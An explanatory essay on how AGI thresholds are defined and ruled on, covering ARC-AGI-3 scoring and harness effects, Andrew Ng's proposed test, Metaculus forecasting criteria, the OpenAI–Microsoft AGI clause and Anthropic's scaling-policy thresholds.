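The foundation made 25 public games and 110 hidden ones, which are harder and deliberately different. It uses half of the hidden games to test commercial models and reserves the rest for a competition. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only the games that at least two of them finished. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people solved each one, not that a typical person could solve them all.

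The score for a completed level is

(human actions / AI actions)²

with a maximum of 1.15, as *VISTA* (2026), a study of a harness for these games, sets out. The human figure is roughly the median among first-time players who completed the level, so people who gave up don't lower the bar. An AI that needs twice as many actions as the human gets 25% for the level. Only moves in the game count, and the AI can think for as long as it likes between them. Restarting a level counts as a move too, according to *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026).

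Later levels have more weight. In a five-level game, the weights rise from 1 for the first level to 5 for the last. Suppose an agent matches the human on the first three levels, needs twice as many actions on the fourth and fails the fifth. Its score is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × ¼) / 15, or 47%, although it completed 80% of the levels.

The human standard for scoring AIs on ARC-AGI-3 has changed since the launch. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes the original standard as the second-best of the ten players. The standard is now the median player. If the second-best player needed 30 actions to finish a level and the median player needed 45, an AI that needed 45 would have scored 44% on that level under the old rule and 100% under the new one. The change made little practical difference in the spring, when every leading model scored below 1%.

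### From 0.5% to 62.7%

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score in the foundation's revised paper, 0.50%. Alberto Romero's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* gives scores of 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The low scores in the spring may have understated how well models could learn. *DiG-bench* (2026) presented five games that imitated public ARC-AGI-3 games but used short strings of text instead of pictures. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40% on the official test, completed every level, averaging 29 steps per level compared with 47 for people. A model could therefore score near zero on the official test and still learn some unfamiliar rules in fewer steps than people. This doesn't show that Gemini could have beaten the official test, because the text versions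 couldn't reproduce all of the spatial reasoning and the public games are the easier ones.

The later scores may overstate the improvement. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public, so it could have trained the model on similar games. The Decoder compares the result with Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this is consistent with training on games like those in ARC-AGI-3, but he can't tell from his test what Anthropic trained on.

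### Why Astra also scored 99.9%

At first the foundation gave every model the same short prompt and no tools, because it had seen how much a harness could raise a model's score. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but it still scored 0% on another game. The harness apparently contained strategies that suited the first game, so the high score reflected the harness designers' intelligence as well as the model's.

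OpenAI objected to a different feature of the official setup, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two settings the company turned on for GPT-5.6 Sol. One kept the reasoning from move to move, and the other, called compaction, summarized the older parts of a long session instead of cutting them off. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* puts the new score at 38.3%, nearly five times the official 7.8%. Since OpenAI says its scores tripled, the two numbers may come from different sets of games.

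Chollet replied that tests could use general settings available to all of a company's customers, but not a harness made for the benchmark. He accepted that models from different companies would then be tested under different conditions, as long as everyone reported the settings and the cost.

ARC Prize therefore tested Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness, which works with any model, carries forward the notes that the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses the model developer's own features for managing long sessions, which in Astra's case preserve its hidden reasoning.

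| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The choice of harness affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. TNW also criticizes a popular comparison, which it had printed itself, between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%.

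Playing in the Standard harness is a little like losing one's memory after each move and having only a notebook. The people tested kept their memories, so the Provider Adapter is fairer for comparing Astra with humans. Comparisons between Astra and its competitors are fairer in the Standard harness, because they all play under the same memory limit.

The foundation's paper defines beating ARC-AGI-3 as being at least as efficient as the human baseline, averaged over all the hidden games. In the Provider Adapter, at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. So it met that standard on the half of the hidden games that it played, but only with its reasoning preserved. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claimed at launch that Astra "saturates" the test. That is true of the model together with the Provider Adapter's features, which added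 37 percentage points.

ARC Prize still thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness. That seems too strict a requirement for general intelligence, since people might also do badly if they forgot their reasoning after every move.

### Why ARC Prize doesn't call this AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It calls Astra's results meaningful progress towards generalization, but is "not claiming that it is AGI". When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said a near-perfect score wouldn't be proof of AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks. ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and AI that improves itself.

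ARC Prize announced in advance that it would keep making new versions of the test, though critics could call this moving the goalposts. The series is meant to measure whatever gap remains between AI and people, so each version becomes obsolete when models close the gap it measures. A drawback is that no single version can establish that AGI has arrived. On this approach, the evidence for AGI would be that designers could no longer find tasks that people learn easily and AI doesn't, even though they kept looking.

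The score also leaves out much of what Chollet's definition includes. It counts moves during the game, a reasonable measure of experience, but doesn't account for what the model learned beforehand. If OpenAI had trained Astra on a million similar games, Astra could score the same 99.9% and be far less intelligent by Chollet's formula. Computing costs don't affect the score either. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. People received about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 if they finished it.

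### Andrew Ng's Turing-AGI test

The AI researcher Andrew Ng proposed a different test in January 2026 in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (Ng, 2026). A judge designs a work assignment lasting several days, and either an AI or a skilled professional carries it out on a computer with internet access and ordinary software. Neither candidate knows the assignment in advance. The judge might train the candidate as a call-center operator, then give it feedback as it takes calls. The AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

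Like Turing's original test, Ng's depends on a judge who can ask for anything, but the AI has to do useful work instead of passing for a person. Suleyman (2023), in *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, had also proposed testing what an AI can achieve instead of how well it imitates people. A company can build a system specifically to make money, but it can't prepare one for an assignment that Ng's judge hasn't yet invented.

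Ng rejects fixed tests mainly because companies end up adjusting their models to them, even if only indirectly. ARC-AGI-3 keeps its games secret but not their format, so a company can practice on the format. Ng's judge can keep both the tasks and their format secret. A participant in *The Batch*, a forum discussion of the proposal, asks whether anything a person designs can be new enough to avoid familiar patterns. It probably can't, but the call-center operator's job is full of familiar patterns for people too. The AI only has to face about as much novelty as a new employee would.

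Ng's test would be much slower and more expensive. Most people finish or abandon an ARC-AGI-3 game within ten minutes, so ARC Prize can give a model dozens of games. One of Ng's assignments takes days, and one isn't enough, because a system that could do only 60% of the jobs a judge might choose would still have a 60% chance of passing. Its chance of passing five unrelated assignments in a row would be only 8%. But at three days each, five would take 15 working days, and a professional would have to do each job too.

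The two tests also rely on human judgment at different points. ARC Prize's designers make their choices in advance, when they create the games and the scoring rule, and a computer counts the moves. In Ng's test, someone has to decide afterwards whether the AI calmed an angry caller as well as the professional did. Chollet had criticized the Turing test for leaving the definition of intelligence to unreliable judges with no clear procedure, and the same objection applies to Ng's test. Using several judges who didn't know which candidate was the AI would help. A test without judges would have to leave out much of a call-center operator's work, because that work has no automatic score.

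Ng hopes his test will reduce hype, and says it would be good if every system failed at first. His test would give the shop's manager better evidence than ARC-AGI-3 about whether an agent could learn her business. ARC-AGI-3 is more practical for a researcher comparing two models that differ by a few points.

### What remains of Chollet's objection

Whatever the test results, Chollet is right that skill at a known task can come from practice, so someone still has to check whether the system can learn. But his 2019 description of the technology is out of date. He thought deep-learning models then resembled the program that looks up the most similar old situation, though he allowed that later methods might generalize better. Astra couldn't have looked up the hidden games, and it usually learned them in fewer moves than people did.

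This is some of the best support yet for the claim from evidence, because the same model is excellent at programming and at learning unfamiliar games. GPT-5.6 Sol's original score of 7.8% is only weak evidence against the claim, because the score rose so much with two changed settings. Before that, Romero was puzzled that Sol did so badly at simple games when, according to OpenAI, it had trained a smaller model by itself.

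However, programming and the games may be closely related. Chollet wrote in 2019 that ARC was perhaps best understood as a test of writing programs from examples. Astra also played rather like a programmer. It kept its notes in a compact, code-like notation it invented for each game. When ARC Prize let it run code in a third harness, it wrote a navigation program for the maze game, added programs to handle combat and patrols, and checked their predictions against what happened. So its coding ability did carry over to a new kind of task, but one that suits a programmer.

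Like programming, the games give clear feedback, because the player can tell when a level is complete. An agent that offends the shop's customer by sending a reminder before the harvest might get no feedback until he stops ordering. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test whether a model can learn from such delayed feedback.

A more direct test of a coding agent would adapt another of Chollet's suggestions. He proposed taking an AI trained on one game and measuring how much experience it needed to reach a given level of skill at new variants that its developers had never seen. For programming, the testers could invent a language in secret, give the agent and several programmers the same manual, and count how many practice problems each needed to fix bugs reliably. Hume's puzzles for an imaginary machine, on which Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than people, came close to this. The testers would need a new language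 every time, because companies could generate endless practice problems for the old one once they knew about it.

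## Thresholds on which someone had to rule: forecasting questions, a contract and a safety policy

Whether Astra's skill at unfamiliar games makes it AGI can remain undecided, but someone has to rule on other thresholds because crossing them has consequences. Forecasters gain or lose points, a company loses its rights to another company's technology, or a developer takes on new safety duties. The people who write these thresholds have to word them clearly enough to be applied and decide who will apply them.

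### Metaculus's two questions about AGI

Metaculus is a website where volunteers forecast events and earn points for accuracy. In January 2020 it asked when the first AGI would appear. In its early wording, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* set four criteria that a typical college-educated person could easily meet. Metaculus later renamed the target "weakly general AI".

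A separate question, about the "first general AI system", has criteria that only some humans need to be able to meet. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* preserves most of its wording as of February 2026. The programming test appears in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on Manifold, a play-money prediction market.

| Question | Criterion | Have models met it? |
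|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Perhaps, but the contest no longer exists |
| Weakly general AI | Score 90% on Winograd schemas, which test common sense | Plausibly |
| Weakly general AI | Reach the 75th percentile on the SAT's math section, working from images, after training on fewer than ten SAT exams | Plausibly the score, but outsiders can't check the training |
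| Weakly general AI | Learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play | Unclear, but easy to test |
| General AI | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, against judges trying to expose the machine | Unclear |
| General AI | Control a robot that assembles a detailed model car from instructions | Unclear, and a coding agent alone could not |
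| General AI | Average at least 90% on a multiple-choice exam in many subjects | Plausibly |
| General AI | Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, at the first attempt | Plausibly |

Each question requires a single system to meet all four of its criteria. A weakly general system must also be able to explain its SAT answers or describe what it sees in the game, so a bundle of four specialized programs wouldn't qualify.

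Several of these criteria are out of date. The Loebner Prize, an annual Turing test contest, last took place in 2019. GPT-4.5 has since fooled most judges in five-minute conversations, but someone would have to decide whether that was the right type of test. A Winograd schema is a sentence such as "The coat didn't fit in the box because it was too small", where the reader has to work out what "it" refers to. These used to be hard for machines but are now easy. The limit of ten SAT exams made sense when researchers assembled their training data by hand. Companies now train models on much of the public internet, which includes many SAT questions, and they don't publish what they used.

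The programming criterion is well below "better than a skilled programmer". APPS collects problems from programming websites, and its interview-level problems are the kind a job candidate might get. A system that can solve all 12 problems at the ICPC world finals is almost certainly able to pass. Proving that it can would be harder, because the APPS problems have been public since 2021 and some of the tests may be wrong, as they were in SWE-bench.

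A perfect score on the APPS coding benchmark would satisfy only one of Metaculus's four criteria for general AI. A system must meet all four, so programming skill can't make up for failing to assemble a model car. Metaculus suggests a 1:8 scale Ferrari for this task but accepts an equivalent.

The criteria also changed while people were forecasting. Manifold's copy of the question has the older wording, which requires an average of 90% on the multiple-choice exam and at least 75% in every subject. By February 2026 Metaculus required only the average, so a system that scored below 75% in one subject could pass under the newer wording but not the older one.

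Someone has to apply the criteria, however precise they are. For Metaculus's question on weakly general AI, either a demonstration or a "confident credible statement by its developers" is enough. If people dispute the result, the question's author and two AI experts of his choice decide by majority vote. For the question on general AI, Metaculus's administrators judge whether a Turing test was well designed. Questions about what a company says are much easier to settle. Metaculus once asked whether OpenAI would claim that GPT-5 was AGI within 30 days of its release, and the answer was clearly no.

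Clear criteria may also fail to match what people mean by AGI. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders bet on whether the market's creator will feel comfortable using the term for the system that meets the general AI criteria. They put the chance that he won't at 76%. The market had attracted very little play money, so this is only weak evidence of what people think.

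### How the forecasts moved

Forecasters' dates for weakly general AI have moved much earlier since 2020, though not steadily. The Decoder once reported a median of January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the forecast in early 2020. That date passed without a qualifying system. The table shows later medians.

| When people forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | April 2027 | |
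| February 2026 | | April 2033 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The August 2025 median comes from Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). By June 2026, Metaculus' median had moved 14 months later, even though models had improved a lot. Perhaps forecasters had noticed how awkward the criteria were, or that nobody was in a hurry to test models against them. Over the summer and autumn, both medians then moved earlier, by nearly ten months for weakly general AI and by more than two years for general AI. GPT-6 Astra launched during those months, but the medians alone can't show how much the launch affected them.

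In the forecast of October 26, 2026, the lower quartile for weakly general AI is September 23, 2026, so forecasters gave about a 25% chance to dates that had already passed. Those dates could still be correct, because if judges decide that a system qualifies, Metaculus uses the date when the system's developers first publicly described its abilities, not the date of the ruling. Some forecasters may think that a qualifying system already exists and that only the ruling is missing. Others may not have updated their forecasts.

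The forecast for superintelligence also seems odd. In October the median forecast was that it would follow weak AGI by 28.1 months. Adding this to the median date for weak AGI, September 2027, gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for general AI. Medians don't add up exactly, and far fewer people answered the question about superintelligence. Still, a superintelligent machine should be able to meet the criteria for general AI if it has a suitable robot.

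### How much the definition changes the date

The Forecasting Research Institute used a much more demanding definition of AGI in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). A system has to be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. An agent could outperform 99% of programmers and still fall far short, because it would also have to outperform 90% of judges, therapists and school principals.

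The institute surveyed its expert panel in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. The experts' median date for this was 2050, and the median for superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting other events, was 2047. Both dates assume that the panel does agree before 2100, so someone who accepts both of the experts' numbers gives only a 40% chance (0.8 × 0.5) of AGI by 2050.

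A survey of AI researchers is a more direct test of how much the wording matters. The median forecast was 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence", when machines outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the "full automation of labor", according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*.

| Forecasters | What has to exist | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users, October 2026 | Weakly general AI | 2027 |
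| Metaculus users, October 2026 | General AI, including the model car | 2030 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines better than people at every task | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Full automation of labor | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals in all mainly non-physical jobs | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters, 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |

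Similar people give different dates when the definition changes. Metaculus users expect general AI about three years later than weakly general AI, and AI researchers' forecasts are 69 years later for all labor than for every task. The institute's two groups differ by only three years under the same definition. Kokotajlo and Lifland, who share both a definition and a model, disagree by about two years on the date of an automated coder.

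The 20-year gap between Metaculus's date for general AI and the experts' date for AGI reflects both different definitions and different forecasters. The institute's definition requires much greater professional skill, while Metaculus's requires a robot. Finding out how much of the gap comes from the definitions would require asking both groups both questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* adds that people with similar training who work in the same organization with the same data still reach very different conclusions.

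The definitions alone don't easily explain the 69-year gap between AI researchers' forecasts for all tasks and for all jobs. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that are better at every task should be able to do every job. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* attributes the later date to the time businesses take to adopt new technology, but the survey told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. Many respondents probably found it harder to imagine a machine replacing a surgeon than a machine doing each thing a surgeon does. Changing a question's framing but not its definition can move the answer by 10 to 15 years. A precise date for AGI therefore depends on the question's wording in ways forecasters may not notice.

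### The AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, the companies agreed that Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology would end once OpenAI achieved AGI. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) describes the clause as a safeguard for OpenAI's mission of benefiting everyone. Microsoft could earn money from earlier systems, but AGI would be too important for one company to own.

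The contract became public in 2026 as evidence in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, the 36-page contract defines AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's charter. That definition is adequate for a mission statement, but the companies had no way to measure whether it had been met. OpenAI alone could decide whether it had achieved AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early, according to Fortune (2025).

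If OpenAI had announced in 2025 that its coding agent was AGI, Microsoft could have replied that programming isn't "most economically valuable work". OpenAI could have answered that the agent also did enough other work to qualify, and the definition would not have settled the argument.

A later agreement, made in 2023, added a profit threshold. The news site The Information reported in 2024 that, under this agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems were able to earn its earliest investors the maximum profits they were entitled to, about $100 billion. Willison (2026) quotes the report in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. The contract could refer to a definite total because OpenAI limited what these investors could earn. According to The Decoder, the threshold was an extra condition, and the system still had to outperform people at most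 valuable work.

Profit is easier to measure than intelligence, but a coding agent that could do nothing except program might pass a profit test. If it earned a profit of $2,000 a year from each of 10 million programmers, it would make $20 billion a year and reach $100 billion in five years. An AGI might never reach that total, because competitors could drive down the price or OpenAI could give it away. Applying the test would also have taken some judgment. It required the *ability* to generate the profits, so someone would have had to forecast a new system's earnings at a company that, at the time, didn't expect an annual profit until 2029.

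The profit test makes more sense as protection for investors. It ensured that Microsoft would not lose its rights before OpenAI had a system that could earn enough to pay Microsoft its full return. The test gave lawyers a number they could argue about, but that number is only loosely related to what AGI means.

OpenAI and Microsoft still disagreed about AGI in 2025. According to OODA Loop's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI's executives, including Altman, believed they were close to being able to declare AGI, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted that anyone could reach such a benchmark. Each position suited the company that held it. As *OpenAI has an AGI problem — and Microsoft just made it worse* points out, OpenAI would regain control of its technology by declaring AGI, and Microsoft had good reason to make declaring it difficult.

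### From an expert panel to fixed dates

On October 28, 2025, the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI's announcement (2025) didn't name the members or say how they would decide. The panel kept OpenAI from ruling in its own favor, but it didn't make AGI easier to measure, because the experts would still have to interpret a vague definition.

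OpenAI also kept control of the timing, since the panel's job was to verify a declaration OpenAI had already made. If OpenAI built an AGI and didn't declare it, the announced procedure gave Microsoft no way to ask for a ruling. Microsoft would rarely have wanted one, though others might have.

The new agreement also made less depend on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, even if they were AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft's Azure would remain the only cloud service to offer OpenAI's models to other developers until AGI was reached.

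One clause did use a measurable quantity, computing power. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop its own AGI before OpenAI declared that AGI had been reached, the resulting models would be subject to limits on computing power well above what companies then used to train leading models. Computing power is only a rough guide to ability, but two companies can check it without agreeing on what intelligence is.

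In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said that the contractual definition of AGI, and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it, had not changed. Two months later, they agreed on fixed dates instead. Under the terms OpenAI (2026) announced, Microsoft's license runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", with a cap on the total. AI Magazine's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn in New Deal* puts the cap at $38 billion.

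Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead, and Brockman later confirmed that the term was no longer a contractual trigger, according to Siegler.

| Version | What would settle the matter | What it gave up |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's judgment that a system met the charter's definition | Any independent check |
| 2023 | The same definition, plus the ability to earn about $100 billion for early investors | A close connection with general ability |
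| October 2025 | A panel's verification of OpenAI's declaration | OpenAI's power to decide alone, and a rule anyone could apply in advance |
| April 2026 | Calendar dates and a payment limit | Any role for AGI |

The version that relies on dates is the only one that doesn't require someone to rule on whether AGI has been built. But it removes the safeguard that the clause was meant to provide, because if OpenAI built an undisputed AGI in 2028, Microsoft could still use it until the end of 2032.

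Ending the clause also let OpenAI talk about AGI without contractual consequences. Under the 2025 agreement, declaring AGI would have sent OpenAI's claim to a panel, with Microsoft's revenue and research rights at stake. When Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" in September 2026, nobody had to verify the claim. Within ten days, three OpenAI executives had used the term too differently for a contract to depend on it. About a week before Brockman's remark, Altman had said that OpenAI was not quite at AGI but would have an internal system he'd be willing to call AGI by the end of the year. Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, thought it had come 80% of the way, according to Huxiu.

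### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules the company wrote for itself, included a threshold meant to trigger safety measures before AI became dangerous. Under the October 2024 version, a model would cross the threshold if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". A 2025 revision required the company, once a model crossed the threshold, to explain in writing how it was dealing with the risk that the model might pursue its own goals.

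This wording is more specific than most definitions of AGI. It names an employer, a job and a level of seniority, and "remote-only" excludes work that must be done on site. But "fully automate" makes the threshold much higher than "entry-level" suggests. A new researcher also has to work out what vague requests mean, notice suspicious results and keep learning about the project over several months, so an agent could be a far better programmer and still be unable to replace them.

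Anthropic at first judged this mainly by benchmarks. The tests worked well as long as models failed them, because a model that couldn't complete short research tasks couldn't do a researcher's whole job. In one test, models had to speed up a program, and Anthropic estimated that an expert would need about 40 hours to make it 300 times as fast. Claude Opus 4.6, using an experimental harness, made it 427 times as fast, according to the model's system card, the document Anthropic publishes about a model's abilities and safety.

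Opus 4.6 had by then saturated most of the automated tests, so they could no longer rule out that it had crossed the threshold. But they couldn't show that it had, because they left out the ambiguous parts of the job. Suppose a junior researcher spends half of each week on well-defined programming and half on everything else. A model could go from completing 60% of the programming to completing all of it, and this would provide no direct evidence about whether it could do the other half. Adding harder programming problems wouldn't help, because the model's ability to program wasn't in doubt.

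Anthropic therefore surveyed its employees. None of the 18 asked about Claude Opus 4.5 thought it had crossed the threshold, and none of the 16 asked about Opus 4.6 thought that three months of work on better tools could turn it into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. The employees used the models for real research, so they had seen failures that benchmarks miss.

The survey was small, though. Even if the 16 respondents were a random sample of Anthropic's researchers, their unanimity would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to about 17% of all the researchers disagreeing. Anthropic also went back to respondents whose first answers suggested that Opus 4.6 might be close, and those respondents revised their answers. Following up is a sensible way to clear up misunderstandings, but checking only the alarming answers corrects mistakes in only one direction.

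Anthropic's employees were no longer unanimous when it surveyed 18 of them about Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four thought it had an even chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. The policy had no rule for deciding whether a model had crossed the threshold when employees disagreed. People could reasonably take the survey's results as reassurance or as a warning.

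### A sustained doubling of the pace

Anthropic's later test is whether AI has doubled the pace of AI progress and sustained it. This test measures the consequence the company fears rather than AI's resemblance to an employee. The 2024 policy already included the idea, describing a "dramatic acceleration" as two years of progress, at the average rate from 2018 to 2024, in one year. Anthropic estimated that effective computing power, which combines larger training runs with better methods, had grown about 35-fold a year. Two years of that growth in one year would be a 35², or roughly 1,000-fold, increase.

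The pace has to stay high for a while because progress is uneven. If a company went four times as fast as usual for one month and then returned to normal, it would make 15 months of progress in a year, which is only 1.25 times the usual pace.

By this measure Anthropic is close to the threshold of 2, because METR's central estimate in October 2026 was an acceleration of 1.9 times. If the test counts only the roughly 80% of the acceleration that METR attributed to AI, the figure falls to about 1.7 (1 plus 80% of 0.9). METR's results varied too much between methods to show whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

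The choice of baseline can also determine whether the measured acceleration is above or below 2. METR compared recent progress with the period before October 2025, while the 2024 policy used 2018 to 2024 as its baseline. If progress had already been 20% faster in 2025 than in 2018 to 2024, an acceleration of 1.9 since then would be about 2.3 by the policy's baseline.

Doubling the pace also has little to do with whether AI matches a human researcher. In Kwa's model, with computing power fixed, AI would have to multiply effective labor by 2^(1/α) to double research output, which is about 7 times if α is 0.35 and about 1,000 times if α is 0.1. An AI that could replace every junior researcher might therefore fail to double the pace because the company would run out of chips for its experiments, while an agent that could replace nobody might double it by making every researcher much faster. The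 newer threshold tests the first step in the claim from consequences, that coding agents speed up AI research, and is not designed to identify AGI.

### Who ruled, and what they wanted

In several of these cases, the person or company that ruled had an interest in the answer.

| Threshold | Who ruled | Evidence | What they stood to gain or lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI on Metaculus | The question's author and two experts, if people disagreed | A demonstration or the developers' statement | Very little, beyond their reputation |
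| AGI under the 2019 contract | OpenAI | Whatever it found convincing | Control of its technology if the answer was yes |
| AGI under the 2025 contract | A panel, after OpenAI's declaration | Not announced | Nothing obvious, though OpenAI chose when to ask |
| Replacing an entry-level researcher | Anthropic | Benchmarks, then its own employees | Extra safety duties if the answer was yes |
| Doubling the pace of progress | Anthropic, with an assessment by METR | Rates of improvement and internal data | For Anthropic, the same; for METR, its reputation and access |

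These interests affect how credible a verdict is. If OpenAI had declared AGI in 2025, the declaration would have been weak evidence, because OpenAI stood to gain from it. An announcement that it was nowhere near AGI would have been easier to believe, because OpenAI would have been giving up leverage over Microsoft. Anthropic has the opposite incentive, since a company that says its model has not crossed a safety threshold avoids new duties. Outsiders should therefore want to see the evidence for such a claim. An admission that the model had crossed the threshold would be more credible, though not entirely so, because a reputation for having the most powerful AI also attracts customers.

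Having a stake in the ruling doesn't make someone wrong, and the people with the most evidence often have the strongest stake. Anthropic's researchers, for example, know better than anyone outside the company what Claude can't do. The Metaculus question's author has no such stake, but he might have to base his ruling on a press release, because the question accepts a credible statement from the developers. METR came closest to having both independence and good evidence, but Anthropic decided how much of that evidence METR could publish.

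## Whether the term AGI can be given a sharp boundary

The term AGI probably has no natural boundary, which makes it harder to decide whether a system qualifies. But people often draw useful boundaries where no natural ones exist.

### Vagueness and the voting age

Many ordinary words have no exact cut-off. Losing one hair never makes someone bald, yet losing enough hairs does. Similarly, learning one more job, such as chasing unpaid invoices, never seems enough to turn a system that isn't AGI into one that is.

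People can still draw a line. A voting age of 18 works well, even though no one suddenly becomes wiser when they turn 18. Age is easy to check and loosely related to the maturity that voters need, and everyone in a country uses the same number. A mistake near the line also does little harm, because a mature 17-year-old has to wait at most a year.

AGI lacks most of these advantages. Age is a single number, while an AI system has many abilities that improve at different rates. Suppose a law requires safety inspections for any system that beats the median professional at 50 of 100 listed tasks. This threshold is sharp, but it would exempt a dangerous system that beats the median professional at only 49 tasks and cover a harmless one that does so at 50. Lawmakers could avoid this by setting several thresholds, as they do with income tax brackets. A system that is good at hacking would then need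 a security inspection, whatever else it could do.

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compares AGI to driving to the Bay Area. The destination is clear to someone leaving New York, but people can disagree about when they have arrived. Vacaville, about an hour from San Francisco, is in the Bay Area by the nine-county definition that regional planners use, but a passenger who wanted to see the Golden Gate Bridge would not agree that the trip was over.

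In *The term AGI is almost useless at this point*, Toner describes AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" of related definitions. If AI had progressed smoothly from mouse level to chimpanzee level to human level, it might have met all the definitions at about the same time. Because AI's abilities are uneven, today's systems meet some definitions and fall well short of others. Serious people announced AGI in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still thought it was at least a decade away.

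Brockman, Goldstuck and Siegler each had a different idea of AGI when they discussed GPT-6 Astra. Fried reports that Brockman, asked whether Astra could mark the arrival of AGI, said "I think it might be about this model". Goldstuck, in *AI is now superior to humans*, replied that OpenAI could have proved it by letting Astra give the press briefing and answer questions about itself. Siegler complained that his computer still couldn't get his mother home from the airport.

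### Essentially contested concepts

In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie argued that some concepts, such as art and democracy, are "essentially contested", meaning that people will never stop disputing them even if nobody is confused. Calling a country democratic is partly praise, and democracy has several parts, including fair elections, equal rights and public participation. People who rank these parts differently can agree on every fact about a country and still disagree about how democratic it is.

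*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a June 2026 paper by J. E. Aguilera Briones, applies this idea to AGI. Calling something intelligent is also a form of praise, intelligence has many parts, and people revise their idea of it when new cases appear. Aguilera Briones doesn't claim that AGI meets all of Gallie's conditions, one of which is that the rival sides recognize a shared example of the concept. His prediction that better AI won't end the argument by itself requires only a partial fit.

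A dispute from September 2026 supports his prediction. When Huang wrote that AGI had arrived, Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* then accused Marcus of moving the goalposts, because he had helped develop the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues but now relied on ten requirements from a bet, several of which sounded more like superintelligence. They were arguing about which standard to apply, so another test score for Astra wouldn't have settled the dispute.

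An institution can rule on a contested concept without ending the argument about it. In 1928 a US customs court had to decide whether an abstract bronze by Constantin Brancusi was art, because art was exempt from import duty. The court ruled that it was, but people still disagree about what art is.

### A procedure for judging definitions

Aguilera Briones proposes a procedure for anyone who has to make such a ruling about AGI. It rates a definition as low, partial or high on five criteria and requires a written reason for each rating:

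- Testability: whether competent people could agree on the result of a test.
- Breadth: whether the definition requires ability in different fields, which nobody can choose after seeing the results.
- Autonomy: whether it states clearly if the system has to act on its own. Either answer is acceptable.
- Comparator: whether it specifies whom or what the system has to match.
- Stability: whether results from different years remain comparable.

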